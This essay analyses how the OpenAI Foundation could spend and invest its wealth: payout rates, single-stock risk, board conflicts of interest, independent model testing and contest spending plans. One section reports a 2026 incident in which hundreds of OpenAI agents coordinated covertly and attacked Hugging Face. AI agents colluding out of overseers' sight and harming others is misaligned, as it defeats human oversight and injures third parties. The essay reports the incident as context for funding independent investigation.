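When returns are logarithmic, η is 1 and the payout rate equals δ, however fast the assets grow. A funder who thinks the opportunity has a 50% chance of closing within five years has a δ of about 14% from that risk alone. The table assumes growth of 5% a year.

| Even chance that the opportunity closes within | δ | Payout if η = 0.375 | Payout if η = 1 | Payout if η = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
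| 5 years | 14% | 29% | 14% | 9% |
| 10 years | 7% | 10% | 7% | 6% |
| 20 years | 3.5% | 1% | 3.5% | 4% |

As with the division between uses, a wrong forecast of AI progress does less damage when returns fall steeply.

The OpenAI Foundation's $1 billion in eight months equals about 0.9% of its assets a year. If returns are logarithmic, that is the right rate for a funder who sees an even chance that the opportunity will last 77 years. This comparison is unfair to a programme in its first year, because the calculation ignores the time it takes to hire staff and sell shares. But almost any AI forecast that would lead someone to fund safety research implies that the rate should be much higher within a few years.

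The formula also leaves out other funders. Philip Trammell's work on patient giving starts from the fact that most donors and governments care much less about the future than about the present. Because they spend early, a patient donor can invest while they pay for today's needs, then give once their money has run out. This is a good argument for waiting in causes where other donors' funding will shrink. But AI funding seems likely to grow sharply from 2027, which gives even a patient donor a reason to give early.

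In 2022, Tristan Cook and Guillaume Corlouer modeled spending on AI safety in particular. In their model, money buys research and influence, which build up but go out of date, and success depends on how much of each exists when powerful AI arrives. They concluded that safety funders as a group should spend at least 5% of their capital a year, and in some cases up to 35%, compared with an actual rate of at most 3%. Their results depend heavily on when they expected powerful AI to arrive. They wrote before ChatGPT came out, and the shorter forecasts since then would raise the recommended rate.

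### Ten years of payouts

Suppose a foundation has $50 billion that grows by 5% a year, and it spends a fixed share at the start of each year.

| Payout rate | Spent in ten years | Left after ten years |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | $25 billion | $49 billion |
| 10% | $39 billion | $28 billion |
| 20% | $52 billion | $9 billion |

The foundation that pays out 10% gives about $15 billion more during the decade than the one that pays out 5%, and has $20 billion less at the end. If powerful AI arrives in year six, the slower foundation will still have most of its money when the period it wanted to influence is over. If AI develops slowly, the slower foundation will have far more to spend on problems that people understand better.

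A single fall in asset values could also erase most of the gain from waiting. Counting both money spent and money left, the slower foundation ends up about $6 billion ahead. If the assets lose half their value once, at the end of the second year, that lead shrinks to about $0.5 billion.

In 2025 Bill Gates said the Gates Foundation would spend about $200 billion over the next 20 years and then close. Its yearly budget of $9 billion is about 12% of its assets at the end of 2024. If those assets grew 5% a year, they would cover that budget for only about 11 years, so the plan relies on Gates adding most of his own fortune, as he has promised to do.

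A closing date warns grantees years ahead and stops a foundation from saving money out of habit. If the OpenAI Foundation chose the same date and its $167 billion grew by 5% a year, it could spend about $14 billion every year until 2045. If it doubled its spending every year from the present $1 billion, it would reach that level in about four years. The Gates Foundation took about 25 years to reach $9 billion, though it was growing with its founder's gifts and had no need to hurry.

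### The risk of holding one company's shares

These calculations assume steady growth, but a foundation that holds shares in a single company cannot count on it. In February 2022 the FTX Future Fund opened with money from the cryptocurrency exchange FTX and hoped to give away up to $1 billion in its first year. It had committed about $160 million by September, including grants for AI safety. FTX collapsed in November, the fund's whole team resigned, and many grantees never received the money they had planned around. The bankruptcy lawyers then asked charities to return earlier gifts.

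OpenAI and Anthropic are very different businesses from FTX, whose founder, Sam Bankman-Fried, went to prison for fraud, but the shares of honest companies can also lose most of their value. Cameron Meyer Shorb, who runs the Wild Animal Initiative, a charity that drew on the same community of donors, told Pollard that effective altruists had learned not to depend too much on any one funder.

If the good done by money is logarithmic, the risk of holding an asset is equivalent to a yearly loss of about half the square of the asset's volatility, which is the standard deviation of its yearly returns. That is 12.5 percentage points a year for a single technology share with a volatility of 50%, and 1.3 points for a broad mix of shares with a volatility of 16%. The OpenAI Foundation should therefore keep its whole fortune in OpenAI only if it expects the company's shares to return about 11 points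 a year more than the market. Selling some shares would lower the risk and make the Foundation more independent of the company.

Drawing grants from several AI funders gives less protection than it seems to, because the funders' wealth will tend to fall at the same time. Even Coefficient Giving, which relies mostly on Facebook money, is linked to Anthropic through its main donors, who moved their stake in the company into a nonprofit last year. TNW warns that a fall in AI shares would shrink the budget for outside testing just as the case for that testing grew stronger.

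If an AI accident caused AI shares to fall, a foundation holding them would have less money when safety work needed more. But if the shares fell because AI progress had stalled, there would be less need for safety work, and if progress sped up, the shares would probably rise just as safety funders needed more money. A foundation therefore has some reason to keep AI shares for its safety budget. That reason doesn't apply to money meant for farm forecasts, clinics or cash transfers, because a poor harvest in Kenya does the same damage whatever OpenAI is worth. The OpenAI Foundation should sell the shares behind those programmes first.

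## Conflicts of interest and the power of a single funder

Holding one company's shares can also affect which safety grants a foundation chooses to make, even if the share price never falls.

### Why a shareholder may avoid funding critics

The OpenAI Foundation held about $140 billion of OpenAI shares at the end of 2025. Suppose it pays an outside group to test OpenAI's next model, and the group finds that the model helps beginners break into company networks. OpenAI delays the release by two months to fix this. Some customers move to Anthropic or Google, and OpenAI's value falls by 1%. The Foundation's shares are then worth $1.4 billion less, a loss larger than the total grants it approved in eight months of 2026.

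Conflicts of interest can distort grants even if nobody suppresses a finding. A programme officer who expects the directors to dislike a proposal may recommend one they are more likely to accept. A tester who hopes to have a grant renewed may avoid the question most likely to delay a model's release. Outsiders can rarely tell such choices from ordinary judgement.

In principle, the loss should not stop a foundation that cares only about its mission from funding the test. The loss reduces future grants by about 1%, so the test is worth funding if it prevents more harm than those grants would have. Part of the loss is only a transfer, because customers who switch to a rival still have an AI model. But the directors can see the share price fall the same day and may never learn which accidents the test prevented.

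The shares also give the Foundation a reason to fund work that helps the company. In June 2026 it became a founding partner of RAISE US, a nonprofit that helps American workers adapt to AI. Not For Private Gain (2026), a campaign by legal and AI policy groups, points out that Amazon, Anthropic and Microsoft seem to have paid for their part from company money. If OpenAI would have done the same without the Foundation's grant, the grant saved the company money and added nothing to the project.

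OpenAI has proposed that AI companies give the US government a 5% stake, which would involve far more money. It has not said whether the shares it gave would be new or come from existing holders. If they all came from the Foundation's 26%, the Foundation would lose almost a fifth of its holding, worth about $27 billion.

### The OpenAI Foundation's board

Nine of the OpenAI Foundation's 11 directors also sit on the company's board, according to the *OpenAI Report Card*, a critical website that grades OpenAI's first year under its new structure. The Foundation is hiring someone to find and investigate grants to independent testers. Its job listing, *Program Officer, AI Model Safety*, says this person will make recommendations to the Foundation's board, so most of the people who decide on a grant to test OpenAI's models will also be directors of OpenAI.

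Some directors have further interests in the company's success. Bret Taylor, who chairs both boards, runs Sierra, an OpenAI business partner. David Vélez and Robin Vince, who joined both boards in July 2026, each run a company that is a large OpenAI customer. Sam Altman, a director and OpenAI's chief executive, has personal stakes worth more than $2 billion in about nine companies that do business with OpenAI.

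Eyes on OpenAI, a coalition of more than 60 nonprofits, formed when the company was exploring ways to end the nonprofit's control. Its members object to the shared directors and want the Foundation to hold other assets in case AI shares fall. Judith Bell of the San Francisco Foundation told The Chronicle of Philanthropy that the restructuring abandoned a principle California had set in the 1990s, when nonprofit health insurers became for-profit companies and their charitable wealth went to new foundations with separate boards, such as the California Endowment.

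The coalition also objects to the subpoenas OpenAI sent to several nonprofits, including the San Francisco Foundation, during its lawsuit with Elon Musk. OpenAI demanded their internal messages and looked for links to Musk. Robert Ross, who had advised OpenAI on its charitable plans, called the subpoenas "distressing". Although they came from the company's legal dispute, they give charities that might apply to the OpenAI Foundation reason to be wary.

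OpenAI did not answer the Chronicle's questions. Taylor gave its general defence when the restructuring took effect, arguing that commercial success helps the mission because it makes the nonprofit's shares worth more. This does not address the complaint, since the conflict grows with the value of the shares.

The legal terms are a better defence. Under the California Attorney General's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025), the company's directors may consider only the mission, not shareholders' profits, when they decide on safety and security. A committee of the nonprofit's board can halt a release, and the committee's chair may not sit on the company's board. In September the Foundation appointed the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano, which met a requirement to add a second director who serves only on its own board.

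There is some evidence that these terms have an effect. The committee's chair, Zico Kolter, testified in the Musk trial that the committee had formally requested two delays to model releases and met no resistance. Two delays are a short record, and OpenAI has not published the reasons for them. But Catherine Bracy, a leader of the coalition, told Vox for *OpenAI accidentally built one of the world's richest charities. Now what?* (2026) that the Foundation and the company are "never going to make a decision that is bad for the company".

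The agreement sets no similar procedure for grants. It requires conflict-of-interest policies, but Not For Private Gain found that OpenAI had not disclosed the details. Not For Private Gain also found no sign that the Foundation had staff whose job was to oversee the company. Taylor testified that the company is the part of OpenAI that "ensures safety" and described the nonprofit as a grantmaking organisation.

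The Foundation has been willing to fund critics of its structure. It gave $450,000 to PICO California, a network of religious and community groups that belongs to the Eyes on OpenAI coalition and plans to stay in it. The grant puts no limits on advocacy beyond those that apply to any charity. This is encouraging, but a critic of the company's legal structure threatens the share price much less than a tester who can delay a product.

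### Who paid to investigate the Hugging Face attack

The investigation of the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face shows what a funder without OpenAI shares can provide. About 1,200 OpenAI agents, which were supposed to work separately, exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and around 700 of them took part in the attack. OpenAI took a week to realise that its own models were responsible.

OpenAI then invited Redwood Research and METR to investigate. Redwood's chief scientist, Ryan Greenblatt, and two METR researchers spent six days on OpenAI's premises, according to TNW. Redwood had its $36 million grant from Coefficient Giving and METR relies on donors, so neither needed OpenAI's money, and a harsh report would not hurt Coefficient Giving.

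Coefficient Giving has a different conflict. Its main donors had backed Anthropic, which could benefit from a report that hurt its rival OpenAI. Coefficient Giving's head, Alexander Berger, rejects the idea that it is "the Anthropic Foundation". He also argues that AI companies should not regulate themselves and that philanthropy can move faster than government. There is no sign that the Anthropic link affected the investigation, and METR's involvement made such influence less likely.

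In November, OpenAI began a pilot in which Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce examine its models and safeguards from inside the company. OpenAI still chose the investigators and gave them access. Its *Our first phase of embedded assessments* sets out rules on conflict disclosures, cooling-off periods and publication. Altman had promised outside researchers "employee level" access, but the pilot looks much more restrictive, according to NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026).

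The OpenAI Foundation may be able to help with access in a way that other funders cannot. The California agreement requires the company to give the Foundation, free of charge, the models, staff and other resources it reasonably needs for its mission. If the two disagree about what is reasonable, the Foundation's board decides. The agreement does not specify whether this covers independent testers whom the Foundation funds, but the board could ask, and its willingness to ask would be a good test of its independence.

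### How one funder can narrow a field

A dominant funder can harm a field even if it has no financial interest in the results. Suppose each funder wrongly rejects 30% of good ideas. With one funder, those ideas get no money, but with three that judge independently, only 2.7% of good ideas are rejected by all of them (0.3³). If the three consult the same experts, the figure rises back towards 30%.

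Arata Kochi, who led the World Health Organization's malaria programme, complained about the Gates Foundation in a memo to his director-general, which *The New York Times* reported in February 2008. He warned that many leading malaria scientists now belonged to a "cartel" whose members' funding was linked. He said independent reviewers were becoming hard to find because each member had an interest in protecting the others' work. The foundation replied that it encouraged outside review.

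Part of the dispute concerned a plan to give infants a malaria drug at their routine vaccinations, whether or not they were ill. Kochi thought the evidence was too weak and objected to the pressure on his agency to recommend it. In 2009 a combined analysis of six trials found that the drug prevented about 30% of malaria cases in the first year of life, and the WHO recommended it in 2010 for some parts of Africa. Kochi seems to have been too sceptical of the treatment. But the Gates Foundation funded the research consortium that produced the analysis, which illustrates his complaint about reviewers.

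In one American school program, the funder's idea failed. From 2009 the Gates Foundation supported three school districts and four groups of charter schools that agreed to rate teachers by classroom observation and pupils' test results, then use the ratings in decisions about hiring, training and pay. The RAND Corporation's final evaluation, published in 2018, found no large gains in test scores or graduation rates. The schools rated very few of their teachers as ineffective.

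The project cost $575 million. The Gates Foundation paid $212 million, and school districts, governments and other donors paid the remaining $363 million, so the foundation's theory was the basis for spending nearly three times what the foundation itself paid. Other districts were adopting similar ratings at the same time, which RAND noted may have made the project's effect harder to detect. When nearly everyone follows the same idea, researchers have too few others left for a comparison that could show it is wrong.

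The Gates Foundation itself hired RAND, and RAND published the disappointing result. That is a good precedent, but the result came about nine years after the project began. An AI safety programme would need useful answers within a year or two.

Large funders can also fail because they do not listen to the people they mean to help. In Stanford Social Innovation Review, Priya Shanker gives the example of Mark Zuckerberg's $100 million for public schools in Newark, New Jersey. She thinks the effort might have left stronger local institutions if it had begun by consulting residents and given them a say in the plan. She concedes that nobody can know whether pupils would have learned more.

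Coefficient Giving supplies about 56% of the philanthropic money expected for AI safety in 2026. If the OpenAI Foundation added $1 billion to its estimated $250 million, Coefficient Giving's share would fall to 36%, but the OpenAI Foundation's would rise to 45%. Together, the two would supply about 80% of the money. Berger told Semafor that the two organisations compare notes, which helps them avoid paying twice for the same work but makes them more likely to reject the same ideas.

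### The 2017 grant to OpenAI

Open Philanthropy tried to use a grant to influence an AI laboratory directly. In March 2017 it gave OpenAI, then a nonprofit, $30 million over three years, and Holden Karnofsky joined OpenAI's board. Open Philanthropy wrote that it expected the main benefits to come from the partnership rather than from the money. It also disclosed that Karnofsky was engaged to Daniela Amodei, the sister of OpenAI researcher Dario Amodei. Dario Amodei and Christiano, another OpenAI researcher at the time, advised Open Philanthropy and shared a house with Karnofsky.

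The grant was large for OpenAI at the time. The nonprofit had raised about $130 million by 2019, the legal scholar Rose Chan Loui says in the interview *Rose Chan Loui on OpenAI's gambit to ditch its nonprofit*. But that year OpenAI opened its for-profit business and Microsoft invested $1 billion, 33 times as much as the grant. Open Philanthropy's money soon made little difference to OpenAI, though Open Philanthropy kept its board seat.

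Karnofsky left OpenAI's board in 2021, the year the Amodeis and other former OpenAI staff founded Anthropic. Helen Toner, who had worked at Open Philanthropy and then at CSET, joined the board later that year. In November 2023, she and three other directors dismissed Altman. More than 700 of OpenAI's roughly 770 employees, many of whom held equity in the business, threatened to leave, and Microsoft offered them jobs. Altman returned within five days, and Toner lost her seat.

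The board seat gave its holder a vote, but the vote had little force once employees and investors opposed it. Nobody can know what OpenAI would have done without Karnofsky, and he may have influenced decisions that never became public. Even so, the grant is a poor model for a new funder, because OpenAI's value has grown so much that no grant of this size could buy comparable influence today.

The OpenAI Foundation has more formal power over OpenAI than Open Philanthropy did, because it can appoint and remove the company's directors, but in a crisis it could meet the same resistance from employees and investors. In *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI board*, Christiano (2026) writes that he does not think the industry, including OpenAI, is on track to make the risk of losing control of AI acceptably low. He wants the public to judge developers by behaviour and results that outsiders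 can verify, which requires testers who can publish unfavourable findings.

### Selling the shares or keeping them

The Wellcome Trust resolved its conflict of interest by selling its shares in the drug company that funded it. Henry Wellcome had left the whole company to the trust when he died in 1936. The trust sold its first shares to the public in 1986, more in 1992, and the rest to the rival firm Glaxo in 1995. The company's managers opposed the Glaxo deal, after which Wellcome ceased to exist as an independent drug maker. The sales gave the trust a varied portfolio, and it no longer had a reason to favour one company's drugs.

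The OpenAI Foundation could sell its 26% stake without losing control of the company, because its power to choose directors comes from a separate class of shares, Class N. In *We got California to intervene about OpenAI's corporate switch from nonprofit status*, written with Orson Aguilar, Bracy (2026) presents this as a danger to investors, since a foundation with no money at stake could still control the board. For the mission, it is an advantage, because after selling, the Foundation could halt a dangerous model without reducing its own grants budget.

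Selling would still cost money. Investors may pay less for shares in such a company, and a 5% discount on $140 billion would cost $7 billion. The Foundation would also miss any later rise in the share price, including one that would help fund safety work if AI progress sped up. Selling $14 billion a year for ten years would reduce the risk of selling everything at a bad time. Even after a complete sale, the directors would keep their own interests in the company.

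The Novo Nordisk Foundation in Denmark owns about 28% of the drug maker Novo Nordisk through a holding company and has about 77% of the votes. It awarded roughly $1.5 billion in grants in 2024, about 1% of its assets. Some critics of OpenAI cite the foundation as a better model because its board is independent of the company and its grants are large and predictable.

That independence proved easy to weaken. In late 2025 the Novo Nordisk Foundation and the company's board disagreed about how quickly to change the board, and the company's chair and six other directors left. The foundation's chair, Lars Rebien Sørensen, then became the company's chair as well. By then, Novo Nordisk's shares had fallen by more than half from their 2024 peak. The Danish model lets a foundation keep control of a company and make steady grants, but it leaves the foundation's fortune dependent on one business.

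### Letting other people choose

A foundation can keep its shares and still let someone else choose the testers. When OpenAI gave $7.5 million to the UK's Alignment Project, another organisation administered the grant and UK AISI chose the projects. OpenAI said its money would not influence the selection. Regranters usually charge a fee, and a 7% fee on $100 million would be $7 million. A regranter that needs a new gift each year may also try to please the donor, so the foundation should commit several years' money at once.

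The Foundation could also let only directors who do not sit on the company's board vote on grants to testers. This would cost almost nothing, but at present only Christiano and Kolter would qualify, and each would have to stand aside for some grants. Christiano founded the research centre from which METR later split off, and Kolter co-founded Gray Swan AI, which tests the security of AI systems. The Foundation would need three or four more directors with no such ties, but people who know AI testing well enough to judge these grants often have them.

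Outside reviewers could check a sample of funded and rejected proposals each year and publish what they find. The California agreement already lets the attorney general hire experts, at the nonprofit's expense, to review certain major transactions, such as a change in who controls the company. The Foundation could volunteer for similar scrutiny of its grants to testers. The main drawbacks are the staff time required and the risk that applicants object to outsiders reading their plans.

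### Endowments and limits on dependence

An endowment would protect a tester's independence as it does a policy centre's, but it would cost more. Coefficient Giving's 2026 commitment to Redwood of more than $70 million over two years implies a budget of at least $35 million a year. A permanent endowment with a 5% payout would need $700 million to provide that much. Endowing three such organisations would cost $2.1 billion, or two years of the OpenAI Foundation's present spending.

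A fund that lasts ten years would be much cheaper. If it earned 5% a year, $284 million would pay out $35 million at the start of each year. The fund would cover the years in which many AI researchers expect the most dangerous models. The Foundation should pay in cash, because paying in OpenAI shares would make the tester a shareholder in the company it tests.

Capping the share of a group's budget that one funder may supply also protects independence, but it can reduce the field's total funding. If the cap is a share c and everyone else gives a total of G, the funder can give at most G × c/(1 − c). The table applies this formula to Coefficient Giving and the $0.8 billion that others are expected to give to AI safety in 2026.

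| Largest share allowed | Most Coefficient Giving could give | Total for the field |
|---|---|---|
| No cap | $1 billion | $1.8 billion |
| 50% | $0.8 billion | $1.6 billion |
| One third | $0.4 billion | $1.2 billion |
| 20%, the TechCongress rule | $0.2 billion | $1.0 billion |

A strict cap now would therefore do more harm than good. It would also hurt groups whose work offends several funders, because they have the most trouble finding a second funder. A funder could instead pay a new group's whole budget in its first year and reduce its share to half by the fifth year, with the schedule written into the first grant.

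The case for a strict cap is stronger when the funder owns shares in the company being tested. If the OpenAI Foundation paid no more than a third of Redwood's $35 million a year, it would contribute less than $12 million. Redwood could lose that money after a harsh report and still keep most of its staff.

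## Published spending plans and a worked budget

Most of the detailed plans for the OpenAI Foundation's money come from an essay contest. In spring 2026 the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel offered $20,000 in *Blog prize for the big questions about AI* for the best answers to any of four questions. One was what the writer would do, and when, if put in charge of the Foundation, whose stake in OpenAI was then worth about $180 billion. Essays were limited to 1,000 words, so even the good ones omit most of the costing. Patel received more than 600 entries across the four questions and gave first prize to a plan for the Foundation.

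### Ending airborne infection

The winner, Jassi Pannu of Johns Hopkins University, would spend $40 billion to $60 billion over ten years to stop diseases from spreading through indoor air. Her main tool is indoor lamps that emit far-UVC, a kind of ultraviolet light that kills germs but is thought to be safe for people.

Pannu looks for projects that are useful whether or not a catastrophe happens. Lamps that clean the air would prevent flu and other ordinary infections, which she values at more than $1 trillion a year in extra output. They would also protect people in an engineered pandemic. She expects AI to make such an attack easier before anyone can deploy new defences quickly, so the defences need to be in place beforehand.

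| Step | Years | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Research and trials to set the standard a lamp must meet | 1–3 | $5 billion |
| Promises to buy about 11 million lamps that meet it | 1–5 | $15 billion |
| Installation in hospitals, schools, airports and workplaces | 2–7 | $15–25 billion |
| A public campaign, and training for thousands of people who would move into government | 1–10 | $3–5 billion |

The steps add up to $38 billion to $50 billion, somewhat less than her total.

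The order of the steps is the plan's main weakness. Installation starts in year 2, but the trials have until the end of year 3 to show that the lamps cut transmission by more than 30%. If installation spending is the same each year, it will have reached $5 billion to $8 billion by then. The purchase promises are safer because they cost nothing until a lamp meets the standard, although the first 100,000 lamps need to meet only an interim standard.

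The trials could also succeed without supporting Pannu's largest claim, that the chance of a respiratory pandemic would fall tenfold. Someone with seasonal flu infects about 1.3 other people on average, so cutting all transmission by 30% would make outbreaks shrink. But people also catch flu at home, where the plan installs nothing. If each person with a new virus infected three others, the outbreak would keep growing unless transmission fell by two-thirds.

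Pannu sits on the board of Blueprint Biosecurity and would hire its director, Jacob Swett, to run the first step. Swett may be the best candidate, but a foundation should search openly before it gives anyone $5 billion to manage.

The plan costs $4 billion to $6 billion a year, which would leave almost nothing for the five uses. A foundation could pay for only the first step, at about $1.7 billion a year, sign the purchase promises, and decide about installation once the trial results are available.

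### Media and politics

Another contest entry, published on the blog The Counterfactual, would put billions into media and political campaigns. Its author argues that companies can ignore safety research until a law makes them use it, and that the research field is too small to absorb billions. Film studios, advertisers and campaign organisations can take large sums immediately.

The plan aims to turn mild support into votes. According to the post, 73% of Americans favour safety requirements for AI. But voters in a spring 2026 Yale poll ranked AI near the bottom of 30 issues, with 24% choosing it, compared with 84% for the cost of living.

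The post gives prices instead of a budget. A film like *Barbie* costs $200 million to $300 million to make and promote, Barack Obama's 2012 campaign spent $1.1 billion, and a 30-second Super Bowl advertisement costs $10 million. One such film, one such campaign and ten advertisements would cost about $1.5 billion. Matching the industry's political spending would cost much less, about $300 million, based on the post's figures for industry lobbying, the Leading the Future super PAC and Meta's spending on state elections.

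The weakest step is from public attention to a law. *The AI Doc*, a documentary with an Oscar-winning director and good reviews, sold only about 64,000 tickets in American cinemas. The Counterfactual attributes this to poor distribution, noting that *The Social Dilemma*, a film about social media, reached 100 million households through Netflix. The Counterfactual does not name a law that followed, but mentions that Ronald Reagan credited a television film about nuclear war with changing his thinking on disarmament.

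The Foundation cannot fund super PACs, but it can pay for films, polling and nonpartisan education. One reader suggested asking a funder for $1 million to test messages for six months, then returning with a plan for $100 million. That would be much better than starting with a national campaign, because the test would show whether the messages change what people do.

Policy capacity would gain little, because voters' attention does not give government departments more staff who understand AI. Safety research would get much of the remaining money. The author would offer senior researchers at AI companies $500,000 to $1 million a year to move to safety work, train more grantmakers, and fund billion-dollar prizes and an endowment. The author doubts that the OpenAI Foundation would allow any of this.

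### New organisations and financial guarantees

*Thoughts on the OpenAI Foundation* also began as a contest entry, and its author presents it as an exploration of new ideas rather than a firm recommendation. It suggests the Foundation work like a venture studio, an investor that designs companies itself and then finds founders to run them. Most of the companies would stay small, but a few might grow enough to use $1 billion each over their lifetime. Sutter Hill, a successful venture studio, invested $3.1 billion in 2021, so the model can handle billions a year.

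The essay concedes that the supply of founders limits how much a foundation can spend. Manifund's *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* (2026) reports that Halcyon Futures, which starts organisations in AI safety and related fields, has helped launch 30, and that they have since raised $500 million, or about $17 million each. At that average, a foundation would need about 60 new organisations every year to place $1 billion. It would also compete for founders with Coefficient Giving, which began its own founder search in September and offers from $200,000 to more than $200 million.

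A studio also depends on one person being able to carry out a plan that another wrote. Manifund's *Twelve essays we liked on EA funding, SF fieldbuilding, and decision-relevant forecasting* describes a winner of a similar contest who argues that writing plans and carrying them out are different skills, and that fields need full-time strategists. The judge was unsure whether anyone can hand over a strategy in this way. A foundation could find out cheaply by commissioning ten plans and seeing how many attract a capable founder.

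The essay argues for funding companies over nonprofits because companies raise money and attract staff more easily. But a foundation that invests in companies acquires new financial interests. Coefficient Giving and Good Ventures avoid this by donating their shares in AI and biosecurity companies to the Against Malaria Foundation by default, according to Manifund. The OpenAI Foundation could do the same.

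The essay's second idea is to use the Foundation's wealth to back an AI risk reinsurer, which would cover ordinary insurers' largest losses so that they would sell AI policies to hospitals, utilities and local governments. The essay gives no figure for the capital this would take.

The reinsurer's main problem is that its losses would arrive together. A flaw in one widely used model could bring claims from thousands of customers in the same week. If the flaw also cut OpenAI's value by 30%, the Foundation would lose about $42 billion on its shares as the claims came in. The Foundation would therefore have to back the reinsurer with assets other than OpenAI shares, which means selling some shares first. It would also be insuring harm done by OpenAI's own products, and cheap insurance can make customers careless.

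Safety research could still gain if the reinsurer charged less for systems that had passed an independent test, because testers would then have paying customers who do not build AI models.

The essay's third idea is an AI Catch-Up Facility for countries such as India, the Philippines and Nigeria. The Foundation, development banks and the governments themselves would pay for cheap AI systems from any supplier, starting with tax and customs offices, where better collection would raise revenue and reduce corruption. This depends on officials acting on what the system finds, but Kenyan clinical officers often ignored some or all of their AI assistant's advice. An official who profits from smuggling has a stronger reason to ignore a warning than those clinicians did. The facility would mainly expand access, but it would also add to policy capacity if it trained staff to check the systems.

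Philanthropy may be too small to spread the gains from AI worldwide. In *More Answers to the Dwarkesh AI Essay Competition*, Dominic compares AI to oil and wants governments to put part of its profits into public wealth funds, as Norway does with oil. Each poorer country would use a national version of a model, and its citizens would receive a share of what the model earned. A reader objected that a country that shut out foreign AI would lose the benefits of trade. But Dominic is right about the scale, since the OpenAI Foundation's $167 billion, divided among everyone in the world, would be a single payment of about $20 each.

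### Evaluation first, then payment for results

Another proposal, from an online discussion of the contest, is for the Foundation to spend little for two or three years while it learns how to spend well. For the first six months it would only renew grants and make small trial ones, and it would hire economists, forecasters and auditors.

In the first year, it would put $100 million to $300 million into experiments that pay for results, $50 million into ordinary grants and $300 million to $500 million into systems for auditing and evaluation. Spending would then rise to billions a year, using the methods that had worked. Each large programme that paid for results would reserve 5% to 10% of its budget for people who found ways to cheat its measure. Outside reviewers would handle any grant that might affect OpenAI, and the recipients would be guaranteed the right to publish.

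The reserve for finding cheats and the outside reviewers are worth copying at once. The delay is the weakest part, because a funder who sees an even chance that the opportunity to influence AI will close within five years would put the chance of it closing in the first two and a half at 29%. The budget also gives too much to the audit systems, which would cost more than the grants they audited.

*Pulling on AI safety with money*, a contest entry, explains how payment for results might work in safety research. The funder would first pay for a public competition to collect ideas. Coefficient Giving and GiveWell ran such competitions for about $100,000 each and received 150 and 49 good submissions, respectively. Experts would then price each goal, for example $1.2 billion for an automatic way to trace how a model computes its answers. Lawyers and economists would write the rules, at an estimated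 cost of a few million dollars. Designing the pneumococcal vaccine commitment cost an estimated $1 million to $2 million, or about 0.1% of its value.

The essay gives a cautionary example from XPRIZE, which runs large technology competitions. The organisers of one competition added rules partway through, and many teams dropped out. Several of the remaining teams met the published criteria but failed a subjective judging stage, and nobody won the grand prize.

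One reader pointed out that most alignment problems have no reliable measure of success, and that AI systems may already be able to work on those that do. The author's best example in reply was formal verification, which is mathematically proving that a system has a certain property. Another possibility is an existing prize from the Survival and Flourishing Fund, which Manifund reports offers $5 million to $20 million for inspections that AI companies carry out on one another under independent supervision. A judge can easily confirm that an inspection took place, but not that it was thorough.

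Payment for results would move money towards uses with countable outputs, such as farmers reached or datasets published. Policy capacity and basic safety theory would have to rely on the much smaller budget for ordinary grants.

| Plan | Money proposed | Main gain among the five uses |
|---|---|---|
| Ending airborne infection | $4–6 billion a year for ten years | Almost none |
| Media and politics | "Several billion", no period given | Safety research, from what is left over |
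| New organisations and guarantees | Perhaps $3 billion a year, judging by Sutter Hill; none given for the guarantees | Access, and safety research if insurers require tests |
| Evaluation first | $0.45–0.85 billion in year one, then billions a year | Access and open models |

### Dividing $5 billion a year

None of these plans divides a budget among the five uses. Suppose a foundation has $50 billion and spends 10% of it, or $5 billion, in its first year. Under the rule for logarithmic returns, it sets each use's total funding in proportion to the use's weight, then subtracts what others give to find its own share. No use may receive more than three times its present funding, because a field needs time to hire and prepare.

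The calculation needs an estimate of other funders' yearly spending on each use. Only the first figure below rests on a published total.

| Use | Others spend per year | Basis | Largest grant allowed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safety research | $1.6 billion | The $1.8 billion expected from philanthropy in 2026, less an assumed $0.2 billion that goes to policy | $3.2 billion |
| Policy capacity | $0.2 billion | Assumed | $0.4 billion |
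| Academic compute | $0.5 billion | Assumed; the British and American programmes come to about $0.4 billion a year if spread over five years | $1.0 billion |
| Access | $0.3 billion | Assumed; known commitments come to about $0.2 billion a year | $0.6 billion |
| Open models | $0.1 billion | Assumed; Ai2's grant and Current AI's first $400 million, spread over five years | $0.2 billion |

The figures leave out what companies spend on their own models and safety teams. The $1.8 billion total has changed little since the summer. Manifund's November figures add up to $1.85 billion, with a lower forecast for Longview roughly offsetting higher ones for other funders.

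With the uses in the order of the table above, the three sets of weights are 50, 20, 10, 10 and 10 for a reader most worried about catastrophe; 15, 15, 15, 40 and 15 for one most concerned with who benefits from AI; and 20 each for one who values all five uses equally.

For the first reader, the foundation's $5 billion and the others' $2.7 billion total $7.7 billion. Policy capacity should get 20% of that, or $1.54 billion. The others provide $0.2 billion, so the foundation would give $1.34 billion. The limit allows it to give only $0.4 billion, so it keeps the remaining $0.94 billion for now. An asterisk marks each grant that the limit has cut.

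| Use | Catastrophe | Who benefits | Equal weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safety research | $2.25 billion | $0 | $0 |
| Policy capacity | $0.40 billion* | $0.40 billion* | $0.40 billion* |
| Academic compute | $0.27 billion | $0.58 billion | $1.00 billion* |
| Access | $0.47 billion | $0.60 billion* | $0.60 billion* |
| Open models | $0.20 billion* | $0.20 billion* | $0.20 billion* |
| Unspent | $1.41 billion | $3.22 billion | $2.80 billion |

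### Choices that survive all three sets of weights

Policy capacity and open models reach the limit under every set of weights. Access always gets at least $0.47 billion and academic compute at least $0.27 billion. All three readers could therefore agree on about $1.3 billion of grants without first settling their disagreements about values.

With equal weights, safety research goes from the largest grant to nothing. The foundation should fund it only if its weight is above about 21%, the share of the $7.7 billion that other funders already provide for safety research, and equal weighting falls just short of that. Each percentage point above the threshold adds $77 million to the grant.

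A small error in the estimate of other funders' money could reverse that result. According to Manifund, Coefficient Giving's $1 billion covers catastrophic risks in general, including biosecurity. If others spend $1.2 billion on safety research, the reader with equal weights should give it another $0.26 billion, but the reader most concerned with who benefits should still give nothing.

The result also depends on how the foundation defines a use. Suppose it counted independent testing of AI models as a separate use. If we assume that other funders give testing $0.1 billion and that the second reader gives it 5 of their 15 points for safety research, testing would receive $0.2 billion, the most its limit allows. Other safety research would still receive nothing. A reader who cares little about safety research as a whole can therefore have good reason to fund testing.

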